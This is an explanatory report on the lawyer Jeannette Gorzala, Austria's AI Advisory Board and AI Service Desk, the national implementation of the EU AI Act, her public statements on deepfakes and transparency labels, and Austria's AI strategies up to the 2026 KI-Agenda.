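# Jeannette Gorzala, the AI Advisory Board and Austria's national AI governance

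## Gorzala, the AI Advisory Board and the AI Service Desk, up to early 2024

Jeannette Gorzala is an Austrian lawyer specialising in business law and artificial intelligence. She has been deputy chair of the AI Advisory Board (KI-Beirat) since at least May 2024. The board's eleven experts advise Austria's federal government on AI but have no power to decide or enforce anything. The board works alongside the AI Service Desk (KI-Servicestelle), an advice office at RTR, Austria's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. The government created both between September 2023 and February 2024 to prepare the country for the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI systems.

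The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state, but much of its enforcement falls to national authorities, which each state had to name by August 2025. In early 2024 the Austrian government described the service desk as the forerunner of such an authority and took some pride in being early, but it later missed the deadline.

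### Gorzala's roles and interests

Stadt Wien's *AI Expert*innenpool Überblick*, a directory of experts who advise the city of Vienna, gives the fullest account of Gorzala's positions and dates from about September 2024. At that time she ran go_legal, a law firm she had founded, and Act.AI.Now, a platform that helps organisations learn about AI and set internal rules for using it. She was also chief policy officer of the think tank AI Austria, vice president of the European AI Forum, a network of AI companies, and deputy chair of the AI Advisory Board. She holds degrees in international business and in law, and had spent more than 15 years in international law firms and investment banking. A speaker profile from the conference organiser UNLEASH, from about the middle of 2024, lists the same positions and describes the Forum as Europe's largest representation of the AI industry.

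SwissCognitive's *Jeannette Gorzala*, an undated profile, appears to be the most recent. It still lists her as vice chair of the board and head of go_legal and Act.AI.Now, and adds that she has joined working groups of the EU AI Office, the European Commission's department for the AI Act. It does not mention AI Austria or the European AI Forum. An omission from a short biography is weak evidence that she has left either, but it is safer to treat both as positions she held in 2024. Board members serve four years, so unless she resigns, her term runs until late 2027 at the earliest.

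Gorzala advises both the government and her clients on the same rules, which also affect the companies that the European AI Forum represents. According to Stadt Wien, she represented more than 2,000 European AI companies while the EU was drafting the AI Act. That figure comes from a biographical note, and experts usually supply such notes themselves. She has been open about her overlapping roles, and the profiles list the law practice, the association and the government post together.

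The consolidated text of the board's founding statute, JUSLINE's *§ 20c KOG Künstliche Intelligenz*, does not require members to declare their interests or to abstain when a client's business is at stake. It leaves the rules of procedure to a decree, which the finance minister issues in agreement with the chancellor. That decree could include a rule on conflicts of interest, but the statute does not require one. The statute also makes outside work close to unavoidable. Members receive travel costs and expenses but no salary, and they must have excellent knowledge of ethics, research, economics, law or technology, so those chosen for their knowledge of AI law will tend to have clients.

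### What the AI Act leaves to Austria

The AI Act grades uses of AI by risk. It bans a few outright, such as social scoring, and places heavy duties on others, such as software that selects job applicants. Someone has to check that companies comply, and for most AI systems that is a national task. The main duties of each member state, with their original deadlines, were these:

| Duty of the member state | Provision | Original deadline |
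|---|---|---|
| Identify the public bodies that protect fundamental rights and may demand documentation on high-risk AI | Article 77 | 2 November 2024 |
| Name at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority | Article 70 | 2 August 2025 |
| Lay down penalties for breaches | Article 99 | 2 August 2025 |
| Have at least one regulatory sandbox in operation | Article 57 | 2 August 2026 |

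Under Article 70, notifying authorities approve and monitor the organisations that certify high-risk AI systems. Market surveillance authorities check systems once they are on the market, pursue breaches and receive complaints from people who believe a company has broken the rules. In a regulatory sandbox (KI-Reallabor), companies can test a system with an authority's supervision and guidance. The AI Act sets the maximum penalties, which reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, but each state has to write the rules on penalties into its own law.

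Austrian officials and business groups knew about these duties early. At an industry breakfast on 10 April 2024, Ursula Illibauer of the Austrian Economic Chamber explained the notifying authority and the sandboxes to companies. At the same event, the head of RTR's telecommunications division presented slides introducing the new AI Service Desk, *KI-Servicestelle* (Steinmaurer, 2024).

### From an AI authority to a service desk

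The plan for an Austrian authority predates the AI Act. On 20 September 2023, Finance Minister Magnus Brunner and Climate Minister Leonore Gewessler presented a package of AI measures, the Bundeskanzleramt's *KI-Maßnahmenpaket* (2023), to the cabinet. They argued that Austria could not wait until early 2025 for European regulation, because by then countless AI systems would be on the market without anyone knowing what was in them.

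The first item in the package is headed "KI-Behörde" (AI authority). Under it, the Finance Ministry would commission a service desk at RTR to advise on the legal framework. The ministries would discuss the powers and resources of the actual authority, or authorities, in the AI Policy Forum, where they coordinate their work on AI, and would settle them with outside lawyers once the AI Act was in force. The government set no date for the authority, but it wanted to adopt a revised AI strategy in the first half of 2024.

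On 12 December 2023 the government presented the AI Service Desk and the AI Advisory Board at the Finance Ministry. Florian Tursky, the state secretary for digitalisation, had appointed Walter Peissl, a specialist in privacy and technology assessment, to the board. Peissl's employer, the Austrian Academy of Sciences, reported the appointment in *Walter Peissl member of Austria's first Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board* (2023). Peissl said it would be important for the desk to serve citizens and consumers too, which became the most contested point in parliament a few weeks later.

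Neither the board nor the service desk had a legal basis when they were presented in December 2023. Three days later, Himmelbauer and Zorba (2023), members of the governing conservative ÖVP and Greens, introduced the bill, *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das KommAustria-Gesetz und das Telekommunikationsgesetz 2021 geändert werden*. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that seven of the board's eleven members were already in place and that Austria planned to open a regulatory sandbox at the beginning of 2024, more than two years before the AI Act would require one. Gorzala was appointed between the December presentation and 21 May 2024, when RTR's managing directors listed her as deputy chair.

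### What the desk may do

RTR has two divisions, each with its own managing director, and the law divides the AI Service Desk between them. The media division advises public and private bodies on AI in the media, publishes guides and studies, and keeps in touch with the companies affected. The division for telecommunications and post covers everything else. Under § 194a of the Telecommunications Act, it offers "the public" support and advice on five subjects: the rules for developing and using AI in companies and public bodies, the rules for technical documentation, knowledge about AI and its markets, AI's effects on cybersecurity, and AI already in use in high-risk areas. It also has a coordinating function, which the law does not define. The desk as a whole runs an information portal on AI projects, especially publicly funded ones.

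These lists do not allow the desk to inspect a system, order a company to change it or impose a fine. Himmelbauer and Zorba wrote in their explanatory notes that the desk did not pre-empt the authority that the AI Act would require, but offered a good starting point for a structure that parliament would still have to put into law.

The desk is also not independent of the government. The finance minister supervises RTR's telecommunications side and the chancellor its media side, except for work involving media regulation, which the chair of KommAustria, the independent media regulator, supervises. All three may give RTR reasoned instructions, and the minister and chancellor must put theirs in writing and publish them. This is normal for an advice office, but authorities under Article 70 must exercise their powers independently and without bias. Turning the desk into such an authority would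 therefore have meant reconsidering who supervises and instructs it, as well as giving it more powers.

The federal budget provides €700,000 a year, adjusted for inflation from 2026. Of this, €500,000 comes from the Finance Ministry for telecommunications and €200,000 from the Chancellery for media. The sum also has to cover the board's expenses.

### Who sits on the board

The finance minister appoints eight of the board's eleven members and the chancellor appoints three. The members elect a chair and a deputy from among themselves by simple majority, with at least two thirds present. Either the finance minister or the chancellor therefore appointed Gorzala, and her fellow members elected her deputy chair. *KI-Servicestelle* (Struber and Steinmaurer, 2024), a set of slides from May 2024, lists Horst Bischof of Graz University of Technology as chair.

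The board has four tasks. It informs and advises the responsible ministers and RTR about developments in AI, including ethical and social ones. It monitors AI inside and outside the EU and assesses what it means for Austria. It also helps ministers and RTR set priorities, and advises the government on the national AI strategy. The board may adopt recommendations, but the statute does not require the government to follow them or reply to them.

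The government's list of members, in Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, gives their institutions but not their fields of expertise. Five of the eleven come from universities or the Academy of Sciences: Bischof; Markus Fallenböck of the University of Graz; Nikolaus Forgó of the University of Vienna; Sabine Köszegi of the Vienna University of Technology, who works on labour and organisation; and Peissl. Three come from professional bodies and associations in the field: Bernhard Moser of the Austrian Society for Artificial Intelligence (ASAI); Clara Neppel of the IEEE Technology Centre, part of the international engineers' association; and Carina Zehetmaier of Women in AI. Verena Krawarik comes from the Austria Presse Agentur, the national news agency. Erich Albrechtowitz works in the Federal Chancellery and is therefore an official of the government that the board advises. The list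 places Gorzala under AI Austria and does not mention her law firm or the European AI Forum.

### The debates of January and February 2024

The bill passed with the votes of the governing parties. Parlament Österreich's *Bericht des Verfassungsausschusses* records that the ÖVP and the Greens voted for it in the constitutional committee on 22 January 2024, while the Social Democrats (SPÖ), the right-wing FPÖ and the liberal NEOS voted against. Himmelbauer (2024) responded to the committee's objections when the National Council, the lower chamber, debated the bill on 31 January. Critics had asked who would pay, and she pointed to the extra money on top of RTR's existing budget. She answered those who wondered why Austria was legislating before the European Parliament had adopted the AI Act by saying that the duties on classification and transparency were already clear enough for companies to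 start preparing.

Tursky (2024) spoke in the National Council of creating an AI authority, or rather a service desk that would precede one, so that Austria could certify AI products as quickly as possible and companies could sell them from there across Europe. He conceded to Douglas Hoyos of NEOS that Austria was sometimes slow to implement EU law and was behind on the Data Governance Act, which covers data sharing. But he said this time was different, since only Spain and the Netherlands had anything comparable. Two weeks later, Tursky (2024) told the Federal Council, the upper chamber, that the desk would become an AI authority.

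The bill did not support those promises. Under the AI Act, notifying authorities approve conformity assessment bodies, which then certify AI systems, and the bill did not give the desk either role. Zorba (2024), from Tursky's coalition partner, was more careful about timing and placed certification and market surveillance in the "further future".

The SPÖ's main complaint was that the desk would serve only business. In the Federal Council on 15 February, Obrecht (2024) gave three examples of people who might turn to it: an engineer whose job application an algorithm rejects because past hires were men, a traveller whose flight to Rome rises from €190 to €430 after a hotel booking, and the parents of a teenage girl whose schoolmates have used AI to make sexualised images of her. According to Obrecht, the desk would tell all of them that it was not responsible. Tursky called out that this was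 untrue. Obrecht, a lawyer, replied that the statute's list of tasks does not mention consumers.

Obrecht was right about the list but overstated the conclusion. The law mentions advice for the public, and the five subjects are a minimum, so RTR was free to answer a consumer's question, but it could not help with the grievance. Tursky more or less conceded this later in the same debate. He said that people who felt an AI system had put them at a disadvantage would have somewhere to turn once the desk had become an authority and could rely on the AI Act.

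The opposition had also wanted seats on the board for the social partners, the chambers and unions representing employers and employees. Tursky called this a misunderstanding. He said the board was deliberately made up of scientists and researchers, and that the social partners, NGOs and data protection groups would have a separate stakeholder forum and help revise the AI strategy. The membership fits that description only loosely, since six of the eleven members came from outside universities and the Academy. The vice president of an AI industry association became deputy chair, while the Chamber of Labour was to take part through the forum.

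Hutter (2024), the rapporteur for the Federal Council's committee, reported that the committee had moved by majority not to object to the law. It appeared in the Federal Law Gazette that month. RTR spent the first quarter setting up the desk and its website. For the rest of 2024, Struber and Steinmaurer planned advice in individual cases, checklists on the AI Act and a series of events. These included one on high-risk AI in June and, provisionally, one on AI and consumers in the third quarter.

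The government's description of the AI Service Desk remained ambiguous even after the AI Act had come into force. Digital Austria said on its website that the country was "already ready" for the new rules and that the desk was the national body that would coordinate and monitor them. On the same page, it said that the authorities were still to be named by 2025 and that the desk would supply them with expertise.

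## What Gorzala has argued in public since April 2024

Gorzala gave the fullest recorded account of her views on AI in a speech on 16 April 2024 at a parliamentary forum on AI in business, and in the panel discussion that followed. The Austrian Parliament's transcript (2024) describes her as a lawyer and the founder of Act.AI.Now. She did not present her views as those of the AI Advisory Board.

### Media, deepfakes and elections

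Her subject was the media business and democracy, and she began with the benefits. She said generative AI affects every medium from text to video, and every stage from production to marketing. Press releases and campaign reports that once took hours or days now take minutes, or an hour at most. Film companies can analyse a script of more than 100 pages in six minutes and predict its success in cinemas with over 80 per cent accuracy. AI could also democratise creativity by letting anyone produce media.

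These are all savings in the cost of making content. The moderator, Günther Mayr, had introduced her with a question about income. He asked what will be left of media companies if Google takes their content and passes it on, and she did not answer this in her speech. A newspaper that halves the cost of an article still loses money if readers get the gist elsewhere.

Gorzala then turned to disinformation and fraud. According to her slides, about 100,000 deepfake videos were online in 2023, 550 per cent more than in 2019, and fraud attempts using generative AI had risen by 3,000 per cent. She also said that anyone could turn a still image into a video several seconds long in under 25 minutes, for free. She named no source. The video figures match a 2023 count by Home Security Heroes, a consumer website, and the fraud figure matches one from Onfido, a company that sells identity checks. Home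 Security Heroes classed 98 per cent of the videos as pornography, so their growth is weak evidence of a threat to elections. In *Rechtliche und gesellschaftliche Herausforderungen und Potenziale von Deepfakes*, a German technology assessment, Madeira and Albrecht (2025) treat politics as one of several areas where deepfakes are used, alongside false identities and sexualised violence.

She did not consider every fake dangerous, and called the famous picture of the Pope in a white puffer jacket fairly harmless. Her main example of real damage was Slovakia's election in September 2023. Two days before the vote, she said, a fake audio recording about a candidate and the war in Ukraine spread hundreds of thousands of times. Slovakia bans campaigning in the last 48 hours, which made the recording hard to correct, and she believed the recording had a massive effect on the election.

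The timing makes such a fake harder to answer, but she overstated the evidence. In the best-known recording from those days, the liberal leader Michal Šimečka appeared to discuss buying votes, and Ukraine was not the subject. His party came second, and nobody has shown that the recording was why.

Gorzala presented the AI Act's transparency duties as a way to curb such fakes. Tristan Post, an AI adviser from Munich who sat on the same panel, doubted that they would. He asked whether people willing to clone a child's voice and ring the parents for money would let an AI Act stop them. Post supported regulation and considered deepfakes one of the greatest challenges for society, but he compared the law to a speed limit, which some drivers will always ignore. His objection is strong against any duty on the person who publishes a fake, but weaker against duties on the companies that make the tools,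 since a forger may be using a tool that marks its output automatically.

### What the transparency duties require

Article 50 of the AI Act divides its obligations between providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use one professionally.

| Who must act | When | What they must do | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | People interact directly with the system, such as a chatbot | Design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI | This is obvious from the context |
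| Provider | The system generates audio, images, video or text | Mark the output in a machine-readable form | The system only helps with standard editing, or does not substantially change the input |
| Deployer | The system recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric features | Inform the people exposed to it | Certain lawful uses against crime |
| Deployer | An image, recording or video is a deepfake | Disclose that AI generated or manipulated it | A lighter form of disclosure for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |
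| Deployer | A published text informs the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or manipulated it | A human has reviewed the text, and someone holds editorial responsibility |

When people have to be told, the information must be clear and reach them by their first interaction or exposure. Digitalzentrum Chemnitz, a German advice centre for small firms, says the aim is to counter deception and manipulation.

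The duties have applied since 2 August 2026. In June, the European Parliament adopted amendments to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which kept that date but gave providers of generators that were already on the market a few more months to add machine-readable marks. Fechner, Cornels and Beutner (2026) still gave the same date and duties in *KI*, a July overview for companies.

### The complaint about exceptions

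Gorzala told parliament that every rule came with an exception, which caused extreme confusion among consumers and in the media industry. To test this, suppose a Vienna newspaper reports on a flood with a realistic AI-generated picture of a real street under water and an article that AI drafted and an editor checked and corrected.

The company behind the image generator has to supply the machine-readable mark for the picture. The newspaper has to decide whether the picture is a deepfake. The AI Service Desk, or KI-Servicestelle, explains in slides for businesses that a deepfake resembles real people, objects, places, institutions or events and would wrongly appear genuine. The picture of the flooded street fits that description, so the newspaper must tell readers that AI generated it. The editor's approval does not remove this duty, because the editorial exception covers only text.

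The duty to disclose would normally apply to the article too, because it informs the public about a matter of public interest. But the newspaper can print it without a label because an editor has reviewed it and the publisher takes responsibility for it. The desk's own example of this exception is a newspaper publisher.

Readers therefore see a label on the picture but not on the text, although AI produced the first version of both. They cannot conclude from a missing label that a person wrote the text. Gorzala's complaint holds for readers but is less convincing for the newsroom, which can settle most cases by asking whether a picture could pass for real and whether an editor has checked the text. Some cases remain hard, because the article does not specify how thorough the check must be, and a realistic picture of an invented street may or may not resemble a real place.

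Her own summary caused some of the confusion, because it overstated the scope of both the rules and the exceptions. She said that AI-generated text generally needs a label unless there is editorial control, but the duty covers only published texts on matters of public interest. She also described artistic works as an exception, and joked that a film-maker would otherwise have to write "artificially generated" on every Minion. Minions are cartoon figures that nobody would take for real, so they are not deepfakes. A deepfake in an artistic work still needs disclosure, but in a way that does not spoil the display or enjoyment of the work, according to the provision quoted by the German digital industry's association (BVDW, 2024).

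There is a good case for exceptions, because without them newspapers would have to label almost every article that had passed through an AI tool, and readers would soon stop noticing the labels. The European AI Forum, where Gorzala was vice president in 2024, wants to narrow the duties further. Its *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), a statement to the European Commission, proposes mandatory labels only for high-risk or potentially misleading output. It also proposes a single notice to satisfy the AI Act, data protection law and the rules on cookies and electronic communications. Gorzala herself asked for clarity in April 2024 but did not say whether she wanted more or fewer exceptions.

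Gorzala seems to have returned to the subject at IRCAM, the Paris institute for music and sound research. The title of her undated talk there, in *Decoding the AI Act*, refers to "solved and unresolved questions" for the creative industry.

### Watermarks and AI skills

The AI Act requires machine-readable marks because people can hardly recognise a good fake with the naked eye any more. Gorzala raised a second doubt about the duties, asking whether someone could use the same technology to remove the marks. Mayr, who knew the problem from the public broadcaster ORF, agreed that people could defeat watermarks.

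Her doubt was still current in October 2025, when the European AI Forum wrote that the technical standards for reliable watermarking remained immature. The Forum wanted the law to treat small providers as compliant if they made their best effort with the standards available. In February 2026, the German think tank iRights.Lab (2026) published an interview that called for a uniform, unremovable symbol that survives each step of distribution. The two proposals conflict, since a best-effort rule would allow marks that a forger can remove.

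An imperfect mark can still be useful. Most people who share a picture will not bother to remove its mark, so platforms and newsrooms can identify a large share of AI content automatically. The AI Act requires marks to be robust only as far as technically feasible. Gorzala's doubt matters most in cases like Slovakia's, where someone intends to deceive. A missing mark does not prove that a recording is genuine, and treating it as proof would help the forger.

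She therefore put much of her hope in education. She said companies and citizens need to learn how to handle AI and its output, and she praised RTR's regular report on media literacy as an important tool. She added that the study she was showing did not yet cover AI. Her slides for an Austrian Economic Chamber event, *Global AI Race*, make the same point in one line, "developing AI skills is crucial". They date from when the EU was still drafting the law.

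Gorzala has a commercial interest in this recommendation, because Act.AI.Now teaches organisations about AI. Her own association, the European AI Forum, was sceptical about making AI education compulsory. Article 4 of the AI Act requires providers and deployers to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. The Forum argued that this had caused severe uncertainty, and asked the EU to remove the article or at least clarify it. The two positions are compatible, since one can want people to learn about AI without wanting a vague legal duty. Education can teach people to check where a picture comes from but, given what she said about the naked eye, it cannot teach them to see a fake that looks perfect.

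### AI made in Europe, and whether regulation is the obstacle

Gorzala ended her speech by asking whether Europe needs its own AI models. The Vienna newspaper *Der Standard* had asked an image generator for Māori warriors, and she joked that the result could have come from the Zillertal, a valley in Tyrol. She said that the large tools come from the United States and China, and that Europe may need tools that reflect European values.

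Ludmila Georgieva of Google replied that engineers in Germany and Zurich develop much of the company's AI, and that Google is deeply European in its values. Gorzala accepted that Google was a major player with European engineers, but pointed out that rare languages provide too little training data. She also called the market a de facto oligopoly of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral. Mistral is French, which seems to conflict with her remark that none of the large tools came from Europe.

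Post gave the better argument against building a European model for its own sake. He said Bavaria was spending heavily on a language model that would probably never reach the economy, although existing models already handled German well. He would build specialised models where Europe has data that others lack, for instance in medicine. Gorzala's position is similar. In Schrack Seconet's interview *According to all the rules of Artificial Intelligence*, soon after the EU's political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, she said that building a ChatGPT for Europe made no sense and that she saw the opportunity in smaller, specialised and open-source models.

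The sharpest disagreement on the panel was about regulation. Isabell Claus, a technology entrepreneur, argued that Europe's talk of caution and risk puts companies off, because they cannot tell how risky an investment is or will become. Gorzala answered that the AI Act could not be holding back innovation, since it was not yet in force. She blamed a culture that does not forgive failure, the emigration of researchers and a lack of investment. When someone in the audience suggested that the bottleneck was a lack of fibre-optic cable, she replied that Europe was short of computing power, chips and electricity.

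Gorzala was right that the AI Act cannot explain why Europe had fallen behind by April 2024. But Claus was talking about expectations, and companies can hold back because of a law they expect. Post added that firms already had to prepare without knowing what the rules would require. Gorzala's answer also stopped applying once the Act began to take effect. In October 2025, with parts of it in force, the European AI Forum blamed the patchwork of EU digital laws for raising costs and slowing innovation. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a white paper based on interviews, also found that small and medium-sized firms often struggle to work out which rules apply to them.

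In her slides for the Economic Chamber, Gorzala makes the more ambitious claim that trustworthy AI is good business. Claus and her partners had expected the EU's data protection law to help their cybersecurity company, but said it never brought in any money. Gorzala's slide gives no evidence for her claim, and one company's experience is only weak evidence against it.

In the Schrack Seconet interview she was positive about the AI Act as a whole. It gives developers the same rules across the EU, and its documentation duties should reveal more about how large models work. But she criticised the rule that presumes a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. She considered such a number easy to circumvent. A fixed number does let a company tell in advance whether its model exceeds the threshold, which is the clarity she asked for elsewhere.

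### Supervision, simplification and the strategy

In April 2024, an audience member asked how other countries help small firms with the legal questions that AI raises. Gorzala said it was great that Austria had the AI Service Desk, which she considered a uniquely good starting point until the AI authority could take over. She explained that Spain was setting up a new authority, while the Netherlands was giving the task to existing ones. In Austria, she said, it was important to start work quickly, create clarity and give guidance.

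In this answer she described how countries organise supervision more than how they help small firms, and she did not say which model she preferred. She had also not named a body in the Schrack Seconet interview, when she asked how "the future AI authority" would enforce the rules. She evidently expected Austria to have an authority and did not regard the desk as a substitute for one. The public record does not show which body she would choose or what she thinks of the delay since August 2025.

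There are few records of her public statements after 2024. In a WomenTech Network interview from that year, *Jeannette Gorzala, Vice President at European AI Forum*, she said she wanted Europe to be an innovation superpower as well as a regulatory one, and acknowledged that the rules are hard for small firms to navigate. Her latest traceable appearance is a talk on 21 October 2025 at a workshop that the research funding agency FFG held at the innovation ministry in Vienna. The programme, FFG's *Wettbewerbsvorteil Regulierung* (2025), gives her 15 minutes on what the AI Act means for applied research and lists her as a member of the AI Advisory Board. For her talk, the slides that FFG published show only the title.

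The topic matters because the AI Act only partly exempts research. It does not apply to systems built solely for scientific research or to development before a product reaches the market, but the second exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which applied researchers often want. In the Schrack Seconet interview, Gorzala had said simply that research was exempt. There is no record of whether she was more precise at the FFG workshop.

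Four weeks after that talk, the European Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act. According to *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the rules for high-risk AI would apply up to 16 months later than planned. The Commission justified the delay by pointing out that the technical standards companies need were late. The European AI Forum had asked for a delay of 12 to 24 months. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), which considers the AI Act excessive, called the changes that Parliament adopted more cosmetic than real.

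The public record does not show Gorzala's own view of the simplification or of Austria's AI strategy. The Forum's statement cannot be taken as her view, because it is an association's position and she may no longer have been vice president by then. The board has taken positions on the strategy, but they are joint positions.

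## The board's recommendations of October 2024 and the new AI strategy of 2026

On 7 October 2024 the AI Advisory Board and FORWIT, the government's advisory council on research, science, innovation and technology, jointly called for a complete rewrite of Austria's AI strategy, Artificial Intelligence Mission Austria 2030 (AIM AT 2030). Almost two years later the chancellor ordered a new strategy, which the government wants to finish in the first half of 2027.

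### AIM AT 2030 and the plan of 2024

The governing coalition of ÖVP and Greens published AIM AT 2030, which about 160 experts had helped prepare, in 2021. The strategy has three goals: AI should serve the common good, Austria should become known as a place for AI research, and AI should keep Austrian industry competitive. It contains 64 measures in 13 fields of action, from ethical principles to finance for companies. An annex adds 27 measures for particular uses of AI, for instance in farming, energy and health care.

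ChatGPT appeared the following year, and in October 2023 officials began to update the strategy. In the resulting implementation plan, the federal government describes AIM AT 2030 as "agile", meaning open to additions (Bundesregierung, 2024). The plan lists 47 measures from all twelve ministries that were under way or planned from 2024. For example, the government wanted to evaluate AI learning software in 100 pilot schools, map the ministries' AI projects and use AI to analyse files in the justice system.

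According to the plan, 82 per cent of the original 91 measures were complete or in progress by July 2024. The figure combines the two, so it gives little indication of how many measures the government had completed.

The board had an advisory role. The ministries' AI Policy Forum ran the strategy and was to keep up a lively exchange with the board and with the AI Stakeholder Forum, which brings together 26 associations and interest groups. But the ministries had started on the plan two months before the government presented the board. The board evidently did not think the plan went far enough, and within three months of the plan's July figures it was asking for a new strategy.

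### The Court of Audit's criticism

Austria's Court of Audit (Rechnungshof) examined the strategy as part of a wider audit, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025). The audit ran from March to June 2024 and mainly covered the years 2021 to 2023 in four ministries and the federal computing centre. Its findings therefore describe the situation before the board made its recommendation, although the report came out eight months after it.

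The auditors accepted that the strategy set goals, but found most of its measures general and abstract. The strategy did not clearly assign the 64 measures to ministries, and nobody promptly settled who was responsible for them afterwards. The strategy also had no link to the budget. Other EU countries had stated in their strategies how much they planned to spend, as the European Commission had asked in 2018. The federal government had not involved the Länder, Austria's nine states, in either the strategy or the update.

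The implementation plan does report about €634 million for applied research projects with some connection to AI, a broad category, from 2021 to 2023, all through the funding agency FFG. The science fund FWF approved another €19.8 million for a research cluster led from Linz. The Court's objection still holds, because without a budget in the strategy nobody can check whether the money followed the strategy's priorities.

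The Court also found that Austria had many bodies dealing with AI but no overall steering at federal level. Responsibility for digitalisation had moved between ministries several times since 2018, most recently in May 2024, when the section in charge went from the Finance Ministry to the Chancellery. That section was also responsible for preparing the national authorities under the AI Act.

The auditors counted 35 AI applications and projects in the four ministries in June 2024 and found shortcomings in how officials assessed the risks involved. None of the ministries had its own AI strategy or binding internal rules on using AI.

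### The seven requests of October 2024

About a week after the parliamentary election, the board and FORWIT published their requests to the next federal government in FORWIT's two-page *Empfehlung für die Schaffung von Rahmenbedingungen zur optimalen Entwicklung und Nutzung* (2024). Thomas Henzinger signed for FORWIT and Horst Bischof, as chairman, for the board. The text does not name Gorzala or show how individual members voted.

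The board starts by observing that none of the leading AI companies is European. It wants the government to put the opportunities first and to address the risks "accordingly". Most of its seven recommendations follow from this and concern skills, computing power and investment.

The board first recommended that the government completely revise the strategy to cover large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and that all ministries then agree on a concrete plan to carry it out. The Court of Audit had found the strategy inadequate for different reasons. Covering language models would bring the strategy up to date but would not settle who does what and who pays. The plan could settle both if it included a budget.

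Next, the board asked for a state secretariat devoted to digitalisation, with enough staff to coordinate the subject across the government. Austria already had a state secretary for digitalisation, Claudia Plakolm, but according to Digital Austria her title also covered youth and civilian service. The board was therefore asking for more focus and capacity, which fits the Court's finding that nobody was steering.

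The most expensive recommendation is probably an independent national competence centre for AI. It would teach the public about AI, help companies and public bodies train their staff, including teachers, and advise organisations on changing how they work. It would also provide powerful hardware. The board cites MUSICA, a supercomputer that Austria was to complete by summer 2025, and wants schools, universities, companies and public offices to be able to experiment on it. The centre could form part of a European AI Factory, an EU-backed facility that offers computing power and support. Gorzala had made a similar case for AI skills in April 2024 but had not called for a centre.

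The fourth point is that Austria should open up more personal data to developers, who need large amounts of data to train AI, without exposing the people it describes. The recommended means are the latest cryptographic technologies, particularly differential privacy. This adds a controlled amount of random noise to a calculation, so that the result is almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data was included. For a chosen parameter ε, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1. A smaller ε gives more privacy but less accurate results.

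The board also recommended that Austria take part in every European AI initiative and play a key role from the start if Europe builds a "CERN for AI", a joint research centre modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It said Austria should also persuade global AI companies to open research centres in the country, as Zurich and Munich have done. These aims can conflict, since the first is meant to make Europe technologically stronger and the second brings in companies that Europe competes with. But a small country can reasonably want both, because researchers who come to work for a foreign company may later start their own companies.

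The last point is the only one mainly about the dangers of AI. In it, the board calls for measures to secure trust in basic institutions, protect the country against hybrid threats such as disinformation campaigns, and strengthen media diversity and media literacy. It does not suggest specific measures.

The joint text mentions the AI Act only once, in a sentence of the introduction that calls for its uniform and effective implementation across Europe. Neither the introduction nor the seven points specify which Austrian body should supervise companies, although the government had less than ten months left to name one. The board was well placed to give an opinion, since at least two of its members, Gorzala and Nikolaus Forgó, were specialists in technology law. FORWIT's focus on research and innovation may explain the omission.

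The recommendation also gives no cost estimates or deadlines and does not rank its seven points, a weakness it shares with the strategy it criticises. A finance minister with limited funds could not tell from it whether the competence centre or the research hubs mattered more.

### From the recommendation to the chancellor's order

A coalition of ÖVP, SPÖ and NEOS took office in March 2025 under Chancellor Christian Stocker (ÖVP). Alexander Pröll, also of the ÖVP, became state secretary in the Chancellery and took charge of digitalisation. A few days later the EU's supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, selected Austria to host an AI Factory, so the application must have predated the new government.

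The old strategy, AIM AT 2030, stayed in place. In *Künstliche Intelligenz in der österreichischen Verwaltung*, a set of Chancellery slides from 5 November 2025, Denner (2025) still listed the strategy and its implementation plan among the country's digital projects. The government produced plans for particular areas rather than replacing the strategy. In the Bundeskanzleramt's *Public AI Initiative zur Modernisierung der Verwaltung* (2026), ministers presented AI as a way to cope with an ageing workforce and rising demands on public offices, and to reduce dependence on foreign technology. The Bundeskanzleramt's *Aktionsplan KI-Kompetenzen Österreich* (2026) deals with AI skills in companies, schools and the administration, a subject the board had wanted to entrust to an independent centre.

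On 14 September 2026 Stocker instructed Pröll to draw up a new strategy to replace AIM AT 2030. Frings (2026), in *Kanzler stampft alte „KI-Mission“ Österreichs ein*, an article in the tabloid *Kronen Zeitung*, noted that this ended the old "mission" more than three years early. The instruction came 23 months after the board's recommendation, which was late by the board's standard.

### The Kipppunkt agenda

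Pröll opened the work on the new strategy with a speech at the National Library in Vienna on 19 November 2026. The speech was based on the Bundeskanzleramt's *KI-Agenda* (2026), a "political discussion draft" that mixes existing projects, new ideas and questions that officials still have to examine. The Chancellery says the proposals are not a final programme.

The agenda's three goals are for Austria to remain able to act, prosperous and human. Six of its 15 fields of action belong to the first goal and cover computing infrastructure, data, security, public administration, democracy and Austria's international role. The other nine are AI skills, AI in business, industrial AI, growth for AI companies, easier rules for founding companies in Europe, technology in the service of people, *Herzensbildung* (roughly, educating the heart) for children, more time for people, and the protection of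 creative work.

Since 2021, the emphasis has moved from research towards independence. One of the three goals of AIM AT 2030 was to make Austria a centre of AI research, but none of the 15 fields has research as its main subject, and computing power now comes first.

Pröll's main proposal is a European Community for Computing Power, modelled on the Coal and Steel Community from which the EU grew. According to the government's press release, APA-OTS's *KIPPPUNKT* (2026), member countries would link part of their computing capacity, invest together and back each other up. Austria is still looking for partners. At home, Pröll wants several small data centres that run on renewable energy, work together like one large centre and use their waste heat to warm nearby schools.

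Other proposals also depend on people outside Austria. Together with Germany, the government has started an initiative to bring TikTok's European business into European hands. It also wants an international AI centre under the United Nations in Vienna, where experts would examine the capabilities of powerful AI systems. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has welcomed the idea. Austria has more control over the planned mission for "physical AI", which would bring researchers and manufacturers together to build AI into machines, vehicles and factories.

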